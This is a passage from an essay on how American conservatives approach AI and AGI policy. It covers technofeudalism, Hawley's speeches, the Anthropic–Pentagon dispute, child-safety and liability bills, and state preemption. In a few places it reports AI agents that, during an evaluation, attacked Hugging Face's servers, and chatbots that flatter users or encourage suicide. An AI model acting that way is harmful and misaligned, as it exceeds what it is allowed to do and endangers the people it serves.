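If engineers learned to control AGI, Moore and Rodriguez's stated objection would lapse, but a stricter reading of dominion would still raise a problem. In Genesis, God gives Adam a garden to work as well as authority over it. If people approved whatever an obedient machine proposed because they could no longer follow its reasoning, they would keep formal authority, but the machine would make the decisions in practice. A Christian who thinks dominion is a task would object to that, though one who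 thinks it is only a matter of final authority might not.

Someone who concludes that AGI needs limits still has to decide who should impose them, and religious doctrine doesn't settle that either. Thiel worries most about a government that uses fear to take power, while Hawley worries most about companies that are already powerful. Christian teaching holds that officials and founders are both sinners, so it gives believers no reason to trust either group without supervision. To choose between them, believers have to judge which group is more likely to abuse its power over AI and which the public could more easily remove.

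## Suspicion of the technology industry's power

Many conservatives who distrust AI companies would still distrust them if engineers solved the alignment problem. They worry about who owns the machines, and a machine that obeys its owner perfectly gives that owner more power.

### Why ownership matters

The argument starts from the fact that a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If one of them built an AGI in the strict sense, it could supply labor to every industry. People would rely on it for news and advice, and governments for analysis and perhaps for policing and war. Elections would continue, but officials would find it hard to act against a company whose product they couldn't do without.

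Competition would only partly limit the industry's power. If five companies sold AGI, they would undercut one another's prices, and a customer who disliked one could switch to another. But this competition would not help a truck driver replaced by AGI. Dean Ball's point about rulers who no longer need soldiers or taxpayers also applies to employers who no longer need workers. These workers would lose their political leverage whichever company won.

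The argument is much weaker for an AI system that does only some jobs well, because people would keep their leverage in the others.

### Bannon's technofeudalism

Steve Bannon calls the result "technofeudalism". He told NPR shortly before Trump's second inauguration that Silicon Valley's oligarchs have "a very different view of how people should govern themselves", according to The Hill's *Bannon on Musk, Zuckerberg*. He also told Ross Douthat that Marc Andreessen and the other oligarchs didn't belong to the right. He called them "progressive leftists" who had converted on election night when they saw Trump winning, according to Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting'*.

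The word has a left-wing history. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, published *Technofeudalism* in 2023. The blurb for Varoufakis (2023), *Interviewed by PoliticsJOE on my TECHNOFEUDALISM*, summarizes the book's thesis as capitalism's regression to a feudal system under a few technology billionaires. A merchant who sells through Amazon, for instance, pays Amazon for access to customers, much as a peasant paid a lord for the use of land. Livingston, in *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*, thinks Bannon obviously got the idea from Varoufakis's book. Bannon may have, but Joel Kotkin had already made a similar argument for conservative readers in *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020).

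A medieval lord judged his tenants' disputes and raised soldiers from among them, so he was their government as well as their landlord. But merchants who sell on Amazon can sue the company and vote for politicians who will regulate it. The comparison to feudalism suits AGI better than online shopping, because it would become much closer if a company's AI ran the courts and the police.

Bannon has also undercut his own claim. In the same NPR interview, he said that the billionaires who paid for the inauguration were there because Trump "broke them", and that the president was displaying them as trophies, according to OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025). If an elected president can break these billionaires, they do not yet have the power of lords. But Bannon was then losing an argument with one of them, Elon Musk, whom Trump had backed on visas for skilled foreign workers.

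### Hawley and Huxley

Senator Josh Hawley gave the fullest version of the argument at the National Conservatism Conference on September 4, 2025. He compared technology billionaires who hope to escape death to Gilgamesh, the mythical king who searches for a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He argued that the billionaires' real creed is transhumanism. In his account, America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, but transhumanists despise the limits that make him common, and AI would take away his liberty. Hawley concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

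Hawley's main source was Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite that would direct evolution for everyone else.

Hawley misread the essay. Huxley was describing how few people had yet understood evolution, and he went on to hope that the species would transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Hawley also quoted Huxley's remark that ugly towns are immoral as if it showed contempt for the people who live in them, but Huxley meant that those people deserved better towns. Hawley's criticism of Huxley's call for "quality of people, not mere quantity" is better founded, because Huxley was a eugenicist who soon became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

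Hawley's speech would lose little without Huxley, since he said AI is serving transhumanist ends "whatever its boosters may believe". His stronger argument is that each recent invention has moved power "from us to them". In his account, smartphones addict children, and social media companies record what people do and sell their attention. AI would shift power over work in the same way, starting with 3.5 million truckers. He overstated the speed when he said self-driving vehicles would put drivers out of work "near instantly", since companies would have to buy the trucks and states would have to allow them. His final warning, about genetically perfected people ruling over the rest, has more to do with biotechnology than with who owns AI.

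Hawley wanted to reserve most jobs for people, give Americans property rights in their data, have the government inspect frontier systems, and make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine. Apart from the data rights, these measures restrict what owners can do with AI without changing who owns it. Bannon's proposed partial nationalization would transfer some ownership to the government.

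### What conservatives learned from social media

Hawley told his audience that the technology companies "decide who can speak and who not". Most of them already believed this. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump, and Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. Simon & Schuster canceled Hawley's book, *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, and a conservative publisher published it instead.

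Before this, most conservatives would have said that a private company could refuse whatever business it liked. Many then concluded that a company with enough users works more like a government. Parler's case is the closest to AI because Amazon withdrew the computers that the whole service ran on, rather than removing individual posts.

A chatbot could influence opinion less visibly than a social network does. A user whose post disappears knows about it and can complain, but someone who asks a chatbot about abortion has no way to notice an argument it left out.

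Conservatives later got much of what they wanted from the platforms. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and let Trump back on, and Meta ended its American fact-checking program in January 2025. These changes somewhat weaken the claim that the platforms are permanently hostile to conservatives. But Musk's purchase supports the argument about ownership, because it let one man change the rules for hundreds of millions of people who had no say.

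Conservatives also complained that Biden officials had pressed the platforms to take down posts about COVID-19. In this case, they saw the government as the threat and the companies as partly its victims. Conservatives who think mainly of Parler will tend to want limits on AI companies, while those who think mainly of the pressure from Biden officials will worry about giving the government more control over these companies.

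### Officials and money

Several people have moved between the White House and the industry. David Sacks came from venture capital to be Trump's AI czar, and Ball went from the White House to OpenAI. Taylor Budowich, a deputy White House chief of staff until September 2025, now runs the Innovation Council, which reportedly plans to spend $100 million on Republican candidates. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* says the group has disclosed nothing about its donors. Popular Information also found pages, since taken down, in which the group called worries about lost jobs, energy use and safety "hoaxes".

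These moves are weak evidence of influence, because the government needs people who understand AI and most of them have worked in the industry. Better evidence would be a decision that the government changed after companies asked it to. One candidate is Trump's decision in May 2026 to call off the order on showing powerful models to the government. A headline on Fortune's *Steve Bannon* page attributes the reversal to "tech billionaires". But the industry doesn't always win, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

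AI developers, executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

Conservative policy groups differ considerably in how they see the industry. The Foundation for American Innovation, which began in Silicon Valley, views AI positively, but The American Conservative attributes much of the foundation's influence to its ability to also address skeptics' concerns. The Institute for Family Studies is a research group focused on marriage and children. Humans First, which Joe Allen organizes with people from the left, is harder to call conservative.

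Sources disagree most about the Alliance for a Better Future. Gage describes it as "pro-AI" and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen and OpenAI's president helped to fund. Littlejohn, who now chairs the alliance's policy council, gives a very different account in *Fighting for a Better Future*. He traces the alliance to a chat group that formed in 2025 to fight the ban on state AI laws. He helped to plan the alliance with Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns for children's safety online. Its aims include making the industry answer to families and stopping "globetrotting billionaires" from building AI that endangers national security.

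The alliance's members also suggest that it is socially conservative. The Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026) names five of the nine members, including the institute itself, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Heritage Foundation. When the alliance launched, the Daily Signal presented it as an opponent of Leading the Future.

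The mistake probably arose because Alliance for Better Future called itself "pro-innovation" in *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), and the campaign finance tracker that Gage uses applies the same label to the industry's super PACs. The alliance spent money on Republican Senate candidates in 2026, but a socially conservative group would do that too. It is best described as a socially conservative group that wants AI development to continue under much stricter rules than the industry prefers.

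### Who pays the critics?

Sacks, a supporter of the industry, has responded by blaming hostility to AI on a "doomer industrial complex", meaning a network of groups funded by effective altruist donors. However, Fortune (2025) reports that some of these donors have also funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The charge is partly true. Public First Action, a bipartisan nonprofit that wants stronger oversight of AI, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. One of its three PACs, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By Gage's count, Anthropic initially gave the nonprofit $20 million and had given $40 million in total by the election. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money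 the nonprofit had passed to its PACs came from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic.

AI safety donors spend money to elect Republicans who share their worries. That doesn't mean the donors created those worries, or that they fund the Alliance for a Better Future or the Institute for Family Studies. Federal law lets nonprofits keep their donors' names from the public, so outsiders can seldom check who funds a particular group. Several of the alliance's members were fighting the technology industry over pornography and social media before ChatGPT existed.

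A conservative who fears concentrated ownership should be troubled that AI money helps fund both sides of the fight over regulation. Executives and investors from AI companies pay for the campaign against regulation, and another AI company is a major donor to the campaign for it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 conservatives had to side with either a very rich AI company or the government. Anthropic sold its model, Claude, to the military under terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk.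 The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

The America First Policy Institute made the main conservative case for Hegseth, arguing that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objected that a company can't market itself as indispensable to America's future and then decide when America may use its technology. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a practical reason, saying that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and asking who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

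These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else and to keep Claude out of a contractor's missile software, but not to stop that contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. Judge Rita Lin made much the same distinction in San Francisco on August 27, when she ruled that the Pentagon may drop Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticizing it in public (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

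Several groups on the right backed Anthropic without having to claim that a company should run a war. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang and Roland, 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that Congress had required the Pentagon to give a supplier notice, hear its response and consider milder measures before acting against it. The brief asked the court to enforce those steps but preserve the Pentagon's power to act. The libertarian Cato Institute signed another brief for the company. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the Pentagon was threatening free speech and the free market, according to BCLP, the law firm that drafted its brief.

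Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. Lin struck down his use of the first, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld his use of the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority didn't require hostile intent because the second law covers "any person". The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to give notice as a harmless error. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, including the dissenter, Karen Henderson.

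The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company couldn't access the model after delivery. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a secretary who wanted to exclude a different company could probably find similar evidence against it. Anthropic therefore had some basis for its complaint of "virtually unchecked power," which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes from the company's request for the full court to rehear the case.

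On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, Lin's injunction blocks one designation, but the Pentagon can enforce the other. Anthropic still went public on November 19, valued at almost $2 trillion. The next day, Michael repeated on television that the company was a risk. Bannon complained about his timing because Anthropic's stock was falling.

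The fights over social media give conservatives precedents for both sides. The demand for "any lawful use" resembles Texas's 2021 law barring large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. But an administration that pressures a company to change its policies resembles the Biden officials whom conservatives accused of censorship.

The argument from ownership doesn't settle the matter either. By Bannon's reasoning, a company that can refuse the military is the kind of private lord he warns about, but Anthropic was refusing, among other things, to help the government watch its own citizens. A government with an obedient AGI could do that without the many officials it now needs, who might object or leak. Anthropic's executives could drop the company's limits whenever they chose, and "lawful use" allows anything the law doesn't prohibit. Congress could write limits on domestic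 surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Elected officials would then set the terms of war, as the America First Policy Institute wants, and the limits wouldn't depend on who runs Anthropic.

### Does regulation help the giants?

Free-market conservatives reply that strict regulation would concentrate power further, because start-ups can least afford to comply. Andreessen makes this argument with his story of the bootleggers. Some evidence from outside AI supports it. The economist Garrett Johnson and two colleagues found that after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology vendors, and Google and Facebook gained share among the vendors that remained.

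The reply is weaker for frontier AI, because the industry became concentrated before there were many rules. The cost of chips keeps most start-ups out, and a law can exempt small companies. But the Anthropic dispute gives free-marketeers a better argument. If officials can already exclude a company that disagrees with them, a licensing agency would give them another way to do it, and only large companies that obeyed them would survive.

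Hawley's proposals have mixed results on this test. Government inspections would apply only to the few companies that build frontier systems. Having to report every job that a machine replaces would burden a small firm more than a large one. He also wants to repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Meta could afford the extra lawyers, but a small forum might have to close. A populist who wants to weaken Meta would do better to keep the inspections and drop the repeal.

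## Rules for products: children, work and liability

Conservatives who disagree about whether AGI is coming can still agree that a chatbot should not encourage a child to commit suicide. Some of them have built on that agreement a strategy of regulating already visible harms first, through familiar kinds of law such as age limits and product liability, and dealing with AGI later.

Brad Littlejohn made the fullest case for this strategy in *Beyond Safetyism*, published in American Affairs in August 2025, more than a year before his essay on the burden of proof.

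### Why warnings of extinction fell flat

Littlejohn took no position on whether AI might kill everyone. He argued that the warnings, even if true, had little chance of persuading a Republican government to act. Many Trump voters had come out of the pandemic believing that officials had exaggerated the danger and used it to restrict their lives. Warnings about AI reminded them of that, and of climate activists who predict disaster and then ask for more power for international bodies. He also thought voters and legislators find it very hard to act on a threat unlike anything they have lived through. Most people knew this one from films like *The Terminator*, which made it harder to take seriously as a matter for Congress.

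This argument is now partly out of date, since a number of Republican lawmakers say they take AI's risks seriously. But they said so after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so Littlejohn was probably right that people respond more to actual events than to forecasts.

### Four nearer risks

Littlejohn wanted conservatives to start with risks to education, knowledge, emotional life and ethics.

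College students increasingly hand in essays that AI wrote. Professors can rarely prove it, and administrators who fear lawsuits from parents give them little support. Littlejohn thinks this harms democracy as well as the students, because a democracy needs citizens with the patience to think a question through. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised a similar concern in October 2026, when they sent Google nine questions about its AI in schools.

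He uses "epistemological risk" to mean the risk that people lose track of what is true. Chatbots invent facts and citations, and he suspects companies have little reason to prefer an honest "I don't know" because it tends to end the conversation. AI pictures of invented scenes add to the confusion. Prominent lawmakers shared one of a weeping girl and her puppy escaping Hurricane Helene.

On emotional risk, he mentions a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself to be with his AI girlfriend, and a man who left his partner and proposed to ChatGPT. He also cites a Harvard Business Review study that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. That ranking drew on posts in online forums and probably overstates the problem. OpenAI's researchers reported a month later that only about 2 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Still,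 2 percent of ChatGPT's users would be millions of people.

One ethical risk is that people who are rude to a humanlike machine may become callous toward each other. Brian Boyd has the same worry about obedient robots. The other risk is that when a chatbot persuades someone to commit suicide, it isn't clear whether the programmers, the investors, the user or nobody is responsible.

### Capabilities and interface

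Littlejohn then separated what an AI system can do from how it presents itself. A superintelligent system could take typed commands, as computers did under MS-DOS in the 1980s, and answer in the clipped voice of C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot. Companies instead build friendly, flattering chatbots because friendliness and flattery keep people using the product. He argued that most of the four risks come from the humanlike interface, so legislators could reduce them without delaying cancer research or industrial robots.

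This was also his answer to people who say that any rule would help China. During the nuclear arms race, he said, the United States didn't test warheads over Kansas or let every well-funded entrepreneur open a weapons laboratory. His account is too generous to the government, which exploded about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada and moved islanders off Bikini Atoll to test more there. But he is right that a country can race and still control who handles the technology.

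The distinction between capabilities and interface works better for emotional dependence than for the other risks. A student who doesn't want to write his own essay can copy one from a plain text screen, and a fake picture of a flood is just as deceptive if the software that made it has no personality. A friendly tone also has little to do with who should be responsible for an agent that acts on its own.

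### An age limit for AI

Littlejohn therefore proposed an age check for generative AI rather than direct regulation of its interface. Nobody under 18 could use generative AI without the consent and supervision of a parent, or of a teacher in class. The rule would cover chatbots, image and video generators, and writing software such as Grammarly. A math program that chose exercises to suit each pupil would not need the check unless it included a tutor that could hold a conversation. He would lift the restriction only as companies showed that they had designed a product appropriately for children.

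He called the proposal modest, partly because companies already claimed to do something like it. OpenAI's rules required parental consent for users between 13 and 18, but signing up took about twenty seconds and involved no check of age or consent. He also admitted that the rule would do nothing about models that escape control, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, cyberattacks, lost jobs, or adults who spend a fortune on AI girlfriends.

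Littlejohn answered the objection that children need to learn to use AI by saying that keeping fourteen-year-olds from driving doesn't leave them unfit for a society built around cars. He answered the objection that age checks violate free speech by citing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the June 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify age. His legal argument is weaker than he suggests, because the Court's reasoning depended on minors having no right to see such material, whereas most of what a chatbot tells a teenager is lawful for anyone to read. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

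In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a Washington technology-policy institute, Ambrose (2026) objects that age verification and blanket bans didn't work for social media. Ambrose favors parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Littlejohn also wants parents to decide, so the two disagree mostly about what happens when a parent does nothing. Littlejohn's rule would keep the child out, while optional controls would let the child in. Many parents don't know which programs on their children's devices contain AI, so in many families the default would determine whether the child has access.

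### From a family agenda to the GUARD Act

Littlejohn had already helped write a broader statement, First Things' *A Future for the Family*. The Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025) dates it to January 29, 2025, nine days after Trump's inauguration. The statement's signers included Utah Governor Spencer Cox, Heritage president Kevin Roberts and the Southern Baptist theologian Albert Mohler. They wanted conservatives to welcome innovation but judge it by whether it helps people marry, raise children and support a household.

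Most of the statement's ten principles concern older disputes, such as smartphones, surrogacy and the right to repair one's own equipment. AI appears by name only once, in a condemnation of "AI sexual companions", and AGI doesn't appear at all. Under the principle most relevant to AGI, government should favor technologies that improve workers' skills over those that replace workers, and should pay for retraining, especially in industries whose workers are more likely to marry.

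Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with Blumenthal in October 2025 to address the concern about AI companions. Its cosponsors, from both parties, came to include the Republicans Tom Cotton and Mike Lee. The day after Hawley introduced the bill, Character.AI, which sells chatbots with personalities, announced that it would stop letting minors hold open-ended conversations with them.

The first version of the GUARD Act would have required an account and an age check for nearly every chatbot. EFF, a digital civil-liberties group, objected that its definitions could cover Google's search summaries and that ChatGPT would count as a companion. The Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill before approving it on April 30, 2026, by 22 votes to 0, as Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reported. Both versions appear in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act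 of 2025* (2026). The amended bill has three main parts:

- **Companions.** Companies would have to verify the age of everyone who uses an AI companion and keep minors out. A companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for instance by expressing affection or posing as a character.
- **Disclosure.** Any chatbot open to the public would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and could not claim to be a licensed professional.
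- **Crimes.** A company could pay up to $250,000 per offense for offering a chatbot that it knows, or recklessly ignores, engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves or others. The first version had set the limit at $100,000.

The federal and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, and civil penalties could also reach $250,000 per violation, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The bill became ready for a vote of the full Senate on May 11 but apparently had not received one by early December.

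The bill is stricter than Littlejohn's rule in one way, because it bans companions for minors, while he would allow them with a parent's consent. It is looser in most other ways. A fifteen-year-old could still use an ordinary chatbot to write all his homework, so the bill would do almost nothing about the educational risk. It is also unclear exactly which chatbots count as companions. A general chatbot might become one when a lonely teenager starts confiding in it, and a company can't easily know in advance which users will do that.

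New York has come closer to regulating the interface. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) describes a law that Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed on October 28. From January 1, 2027, companies may not offer minors a chatbot that poses as human, flatters them, or draws on personal details they shared more than 12 hours earlier. Teenagers in New York will still be able to use chatbots without these features.

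### Letting people sue

The AI LEAD Act, U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would rely on lawsuits. Its lead sponsor is Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley is its main Republican backer. The bill would make the developer of an AI system liable for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be liable for such a defect even after taking every possible care.

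Someone suing over a system's design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. A developer could avoid liability for failing to warn about an obvious risk, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. A business that merely uses an AI system would usually be liable only if it substantially altered the system or deliberately misused it. Companies could not use their terms of service to take away the right to sue.

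Individuals, groups of victims, and state and federal attorneys general could sue, generally within four years of discovering the harm. They could seek damages and court orders, and the federal attorney general could also seek civil penalties, for which the bill sets no amount. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal in mid-October, more than a year after Durbin introduced it. It will expire unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, and Durbin is retiring. The approach may well return, since *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group has urged lawmakers to adopt AI liability rules.

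Some victims can already sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against Character.AI over the death of her fourteen-year-old son. The bill would keep other courts from deciding that software isn't a product. Republicans spent decades trying to limit product lawsuits, so many will dislike the bill. But a conservative who distrusts regulators has a reason to prefer it to licensing, because a company could release a product without an official's permission and would only have to pay for the damage it caused.

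### Work and the lesson of globalization

Many conservatives now regret how their side handled trade with China. Economists told them that cheap imports would make the country richer and that displaced workers would find other jobs. The country did get richer. But David Autor and other economists found that Chinese competition eliminated about two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, that the losses fell heavily on certain factory towns, and that many of the workers never recovered their earnings. Marriage declined in those towns too. The Heritage Foundation paper says conservatives "can and should do better this time".

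Conservatives who worry about work apply this lesson to AI. They argue that if economists were right about the total gain from trade but wrong about how easily workers would adjust, their assurances about AI may have the same flaw, and Congress should prepare before jobs are lost. In his 2025 speech, Hawley cited an executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and asked whether the people who lost them would be "sweeping floors at a data center". Joel Thayer wrote in the Washington Examiner that a society is "deeply broken" if it sacrifices job security and family stability to maximize productivity.

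Free-market conservatives answer that productivity growth raises wages over time. Swanson and Richards argue that some jobs should disappear, pointing to health care, where wasteful ways of working burden every family that pays for insurance. They expect work to change radically without becoming obsolete, and would help displaced workers adjust. Littlejohn adds, as another reason for caution, that nearly all earlier warnings about machines were false alarms and that some diverted blame from globalization.

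In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers by AI, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers.

These figures fit the free-market view of the economy as a whole, but the gap among young workers is the kind of concentrated loss that conservatives overlooked with trade. Retraining might help less with AGI than it did with trade, because the new job might soon disappear too, whereas a laid-off furniture worker could retrain for a job that imports didn't threaten, such as nursing.

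Hawley's bill on job losses is much milder than his speech. He and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. It apparently never left committee. The bill would rely on publicity and wouldn't stop anyone from automating a job. Companies would also have trouble reporting accurately. A firm that cuts staff after a bad year may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI, and one that stops hiring graduates may not count that as a layoff.

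Better information might not be enough. Under a program that began in 1962, the Labor Department certified groups of workers who had lost their jobs to imports and offered them retraining. So the government had a record of many of the losses from trade as they happened, and it still did too little about them.

### What the rules would have done in July

Age checks and notices that a chatbot isn't human would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and they were exchanging messages with other agents, not with children. The GUARD Act applies to companies that offer chatbots to the public, and New York's law applies to features that companies offer minors. Making the agents sound like robots would not have made them any worse at breaking into servers. Littlejohn's own example of a superintelligence with an MS-DOS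 interface also illustrates that a system can be capable without seeming human.

The AI LEAD Act comes closer, because it covers harm to businesses as well as consumers. But someone alleging a design defect would have to show that a safer design was available at the time of "sale or distribution". OpenAI could have argued that it wasn't selling or distributing anything when its agents misbehaved in its own test.

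Hawley responded to attacks of this kind with another bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face criminal charges and lawsuits if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable. OpenAI rates its own models for cyber risk, so it would have had difficulty claiming ignorance, and the dispute would have been over whether its precautions were reasonable.

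This bill regulates what a system can do, and it might have made OpenAI more careful in July. It would be much less useful against a catastrophe. A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so a firm worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a $100 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. The threat of prison helps somewhat, but no one could be prosecuted after human extinction. Hawley doesn't claim to have solved that problem. He said at a September 30 hearing that he didn't know whether AI threatens humanity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and he complained about executives who talk about the end of the world while avoiding blame.

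### Do small rules lead to larger ones?

Littlejohn argued in American Affairs that tackling the measurable risks first would give legislators "clarity, experience, and political categories" for the larger ones. Hawley's record supports this argument. Within about a year, his focus moved from chatbots that harm children to agents that hack, and he still treated AI as a product whose maker should pay for the damage. The Alliance for a Better Future has similarly added national security to its earlier concerns.

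Most of the evidence against him comes from Congress. In 2022, senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make social media companies take reasonable care to protect minors. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked quick passage of it again just before the 2026 election recess, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. The House had passed its own package in June by 266 votes to 117, but without the duty of care, and the Senate bill's main sponsors refused to support it. Congress can pass small rules, such as the 2025 law against intimate deepfakes. But if it takes more than four years to protect children, it may not get to the larger rules before they are needed.

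Experience with small rules also helps only if the larger ones require similar skills. Officials who enforce an age limit will learn about identity documents and app stores, which won't help them judge whether a model can escape its developer's control. Judges and legislators would learn more from liability lawsuits, because plaintiffs can question a company's engineers under oath and force it to hand over internal documents, which would show how developers actually make decisions about safety.

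Littlejohn wanted the barrier to stay in place until a company had shown that its product was suitable for children. The GUARD Act leaves out this requirement, which is the part of his proposal most useful for regulating AGI. He later wanted the same burden of proof for AI in general, and a legislature that had applied it to homework software could apply it to a frontier model. The GUARD Act, the AI LEAD Act and the bill on hacking agents instead let a company release a general-purpose system first, then punish the company if something goes wrong.

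## Who may regulate: states, Congress and the president

Congress has passed very few AI laws, so states have passed most of the ones America has. Conservatives who want rules for AI must also decide whether the federal government should be able to stop states from making them. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress can displace state rules on most commercial subjects, a power lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a ceiling, which forbids states from requiring more, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. It can also block state rules without writing any of its own.

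### Federalism against a national market

Conservatives usually defend both the right of states to govern themselves and the freedom of businesses to sell across one national market, but these often conflict in AI regulation.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who used to work at Google, argues for letting states regulate AI. He told a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the other side, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, told the same panel as Fiefia that some laws make websites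 check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Supporters of federal preemption also point out that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's rules could govern Texans, who can't vote in California.

Schruers's group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about growth. The group's count of state bills is more useful. Legislators introduced 1,134 in 2025 but enacted 131, so counting proposals greatly overstates the patchwork of state laws.

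State laws don't slow frontier developers much, which weakens Houchin's point about China. The frontier laws in California and New York mostly require disclosure, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford. Schruers says inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most. He may well be right, but small businesses aren't the companies competing with China to build AGI.

Fiefia would have states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and have Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The American Mind's "subsidiarity with coordination" is almost the same division. Fiefia's own bill in Utah would make frontier developers publish safety plans, a subject his division would leave to Washington. He defends the bill by saying that states have stepped in because Congress hasn't acted.

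### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI for ten years, without federal rules to replace them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterward that she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no because of it. Her vote alone would have defeated the bill. The provision passed because it was part of a huge bill that Trump badly wanted, so the vote is poor evidence that House Republicans had weighed federalism and decided against it.

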